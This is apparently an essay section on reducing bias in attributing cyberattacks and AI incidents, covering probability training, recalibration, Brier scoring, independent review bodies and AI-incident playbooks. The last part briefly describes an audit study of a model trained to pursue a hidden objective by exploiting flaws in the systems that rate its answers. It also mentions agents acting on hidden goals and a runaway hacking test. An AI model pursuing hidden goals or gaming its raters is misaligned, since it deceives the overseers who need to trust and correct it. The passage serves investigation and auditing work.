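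Hiding context from investigators is harder with computer evidence than with fingerprints, because the evidence may reveal the context. The program that attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics contained the organisers' login details, so anyone who examined it for long would have guessed the victim. Hiding names is easier with AI incidents. An investigator could read an agent's transcript with the developer's name removed and write down what the agent appeared to know before reading the developer's explanation.

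Sequential unmasking keeps the prior in the investigation but allows it to be counted only once, when someone combines the examiner's findings with what is known about the suspects.

### Training, averaging and recalibration

Short training in probability has a better record than ACH. David Mandel (2015) briefly taught 43 intelligence analysts to organise the numbers in a Bayesian problem, and their answers afterwards were closer to Bayes' rule. He tested them immediately, so the experiment doesn't show whether the improvement lasted or carried over to cases without clear numbers.

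Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) have stronger evidence in *Developing expert political judgment*. They gave some volunteers less than an hour of training in judging probabilities. Over a four-year series of tournaments, the trained volunteers' forecasts of world events were consistently 6% to 11% more accurate than those of untrained volunteers, a modest gain for very little effort. But the forecasters learned how each question turned out, which investigators of cyberattacks often never do.

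Agencies can also improve judgements after people have made them. Suppose an analyst gives A 70%, B 40% and everyone else 20%, which adds up to 130%. The simplest correction subtracts the same amount from each figure, which gives 60%, 30% and 10%. Correcting the 50 British analysts' estimates this way reduced their average error from 23 percentage points to 15. Averaging all the corrected estimates reduced it to 9, and averaging those of only two or three people achieved most of that gain.

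Averaging made even random numbers more accurate, so much of the improvement came from cancelling out random errors. But larger groups of analysts also ranked the four tribes better, whereas averaging more random numbers did not improve the ranking.

Neither method can correct an error that everyone shares. Suppose each analyst's estimate contains a random error of about 15 points and the same 10-point bias towards A. One analyst's typical error is then 18 points. Averaging five analysts' estimates reduces it to 12, but no number of analysts can get it below 10. Making the probabilities add up to 100% also can't add a suspect who was left out. The five probabilities that ChatGPT gave in the WhisperGate case added up to 330%. Subtracting 46 points from each brings the total to 100%, but still assigns no probability to Ember Bear, the group that prosecutors later tied to the attack.

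Statistical recalibration corrects for known overconfidence or underconfidence. In 2014 Mandel and Alan Barnes reported that Canadian strategic intelligence analysts were underconfident in more than 1,500 forecasts. Moving the forecasts closer to 0% or 100% removed much of this error. When there are two possibilities, a common way to do this is to square the odds, which turns 70% into 84%.

An investigator who counts a 70% prior twice also squares the odds, which raises the estimate to about 84%. Squaring the odds would be right if the events to which analysts gave 70% had happened 84% of the time. An agency that adopted the adjustment without checking its own results could make sound attributions overconfident.

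### Reporting the prior and the evidence separately

If an agency publishes its prior and the likelihoods in separate columns, a reader who disagrees with the prior can substitute another and recalculate the conclusion. The reader can't do this with a report that gives only "A, high confidence". In the missing database case, multiplying the likelihoods of the three clues gives 0.036 for hackers, 0.021 for an employee and 0.045 for a faulty script.

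| Explanation | Company's prior | Combined likelihood | Company's posterior | Insurer's prior | Insurer's posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackers | 5% | 0.036 | 4% | 60% | 62% |
| Employee | 15% | 0.021 | 8% | 20% | 12% |
| Faulty script | 80% | 0.045 | 88% | 20% | 26% |

The company's insurer has just seen the same kind of deletion at several other customers, so it starts out 60% sure that hackers were responsible. It can recalculate the result with its own priors. The two now disagree about the cause, but they can see that the disagreement comes entirely from their priors. The evidence hardly distinguishes hackers from a faulty script, so they should look for more evidence or compare their records of past cases instead of arguing about the login.

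In a useful report, analysts would also state where the prior came from, which clues they counted as a single clue, which searches found nothing, and how much probability they left for unlisted explanations. If they can't defend an exact likelihood, they can give a range. A spy agency may need to hide the source of a clue, but it can often publish how strongly the clue favours one suspect. Readers would have to trust that figure, but they could check how the agency combined it with everything else.

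None of this helps if analysts choose likelihoods that lead to the answer they already believe. The priors and the likelihoods should therefore come from different people, or one person should write down the likelihoods before seeing the priors.

### Scoring attributions like forecasts

*The psychology of intelligence analysis* (Mellers et al., 2015) recounts how a report for the US National Academy of Sciences urged intelligence agencies to track the accuracy of their analysts' forecasts. The government responded with a forecasting competition. Agencies could score attributions the same way, by recording a probability for each suspect and comparing it with the truth once it is known.

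The Brier score is a common measure. For each suspect, take the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for the culprit and 0 for everyone else. Square the differences and add them up:

Brier score = Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

A score of 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. An analyst who gives A 60%, B 30% and others 10% scores 0.26 if A did it and 0.86 if B did. A bolder analyst who gives A 90%, B 5% and others 5% scores 0.015 if A did it and 1.715 if not. If the first analyst's probabilities are right, the first analyst will average 0.54 over many such cases and the bolder one 0.695. Analysts therefore get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe.

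It is difficult to find out who was actually responsible. Confessions and convictions settle some cases, but those cases aren't typical, because careless attackers get caught more often and police can arrest people only in countries they can reach. Suppose an agency attributes 100 easy cases and gets 95% of them right, and 100 hard cases and gets 60% right. The truth comes out in half of the easy cases but only a tenth of the hard ones. Judged by those 60 cases, the agency would look about 89% accurate, although its accuracy across all 200 is 77.5%.

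If the agency knows how often each kind of case is settled, it can correct for this by counting each settled easy case twice and each settled hard case ten times, which gives 77.5% again. But only ten hard cases then make up half of the total weight, so one surprising confession could change the result by five percentage points.

The answers used to score attributions can also be wrong. In 1990 a scorer would have taken the Central Park convictions, since overturned, as proof that the police were right. An indictment is even weaker evidence, because prosecutors may have relied on the attribution that the scorer is trying to check. Scorers should prefer evidence that doesn't depend on the original attribution, such as DNA or an attacker's own records, and report how many cases remain unsettled.

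### Independent attribution bodies

An agency that scores its own attributions also has a motive to choose favourable cases. Several proposals would give the work to an outside body. In *Stateless Attribution* (2017), Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND proposed that an international consortium of technical experts from companies and universities investigate major cyberattacks. They left governments out so that rivals would find the consortium's conclusions easier to believe.

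Investigations of chemical weapons attacks in Syria provide a precedent. From 2015 to 2017, a joint team from the United Nations and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) investigated who was responsible. It blamed the Syrian government for some attacks and Islamic State for others. This made its work more credible, because outsiders would learn little from a body that always named the same culprit. Russia, Syria's ally, then vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate. In 2018 the OPCW's member states, none of which could veto the decision, set up a new team by majority vote. In 2020 that team attributed three attacks to the Syrian air force.

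The United States tried a domestic version for computer security, the Cyber Safety Review Board, which was created in 2022 and included officials and company experts. In 2024 the board published a report that strongly criticized Microsoft for failing to stop a Chinese intrusion, even though it had no power to demand documents. The government dismissed the board's members in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American phone companies.

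A new independent body would have fewer motives for naming a convenient culprit, but its experts may still share expectations if they have read the same public reports. They may also lack the best evidence, since governments rarely share intercepted messages and companies rarely share complete logs. The body would probably benefit most from a right to obtain evidence and a duty to publish its reasoning. It would also need a budget and a mandate that the countries or companies it investigates can't cancel.

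### Playbooks for AI incidents

In June 2026, AI Investigations published two early guides to investigating AI incidents. The first covers the four hours after an agent does something harmful and includes five standard hypotheses. The second covers how to question and rerun a model, and treats findings as "rates, not facts", since the same model may behave differently next time.

Starting with five explanations is better than starting with one, but O'Brien found that bias fell when people explained how the favoured suspect might be innocent, not when they named additional suspects. A playbook should therefore require the best case against the leading explanation as well as a list of alternatives. The list also needs a catch-all entry, because someone drafting it early in 2026 would probably not have included another company's runaway hacking test.

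Preserving records may do more good than any rule about hypotheses, because no method of reasoning can recover a deleted transcript. AI Investigations says there is still no standard for preserving the commands an agent ran or the contents of its working memory when it failed. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to investigate serious incidents involving high-risk systems without altering the evidence, but doesn't specify how. A developer could start by automatically storing the exact model version, the agent's instructions and its commands on a machine the agent can't reach.

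Both guides are first versions based on public accounts of past incidents, and their author is asking for reports of what worked. Researchers could test the guides on incidents whose causes they already know. They could give one agent a false instruction and train another to pursue a hidden goal, then see whether investigators can tell the resulting incidents apart.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the systems that rate AI answers, then asked four teams to discover what was wrong with it. The three teams that succeeded could inspect the model's internal workings and training data as well as send it questions, while the fourth could only send it questions. With only four teams, the difference could be due to skill or luck, but the result suggests that a playbook will help outside investigators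 much less if the developer won't let them examine the model.
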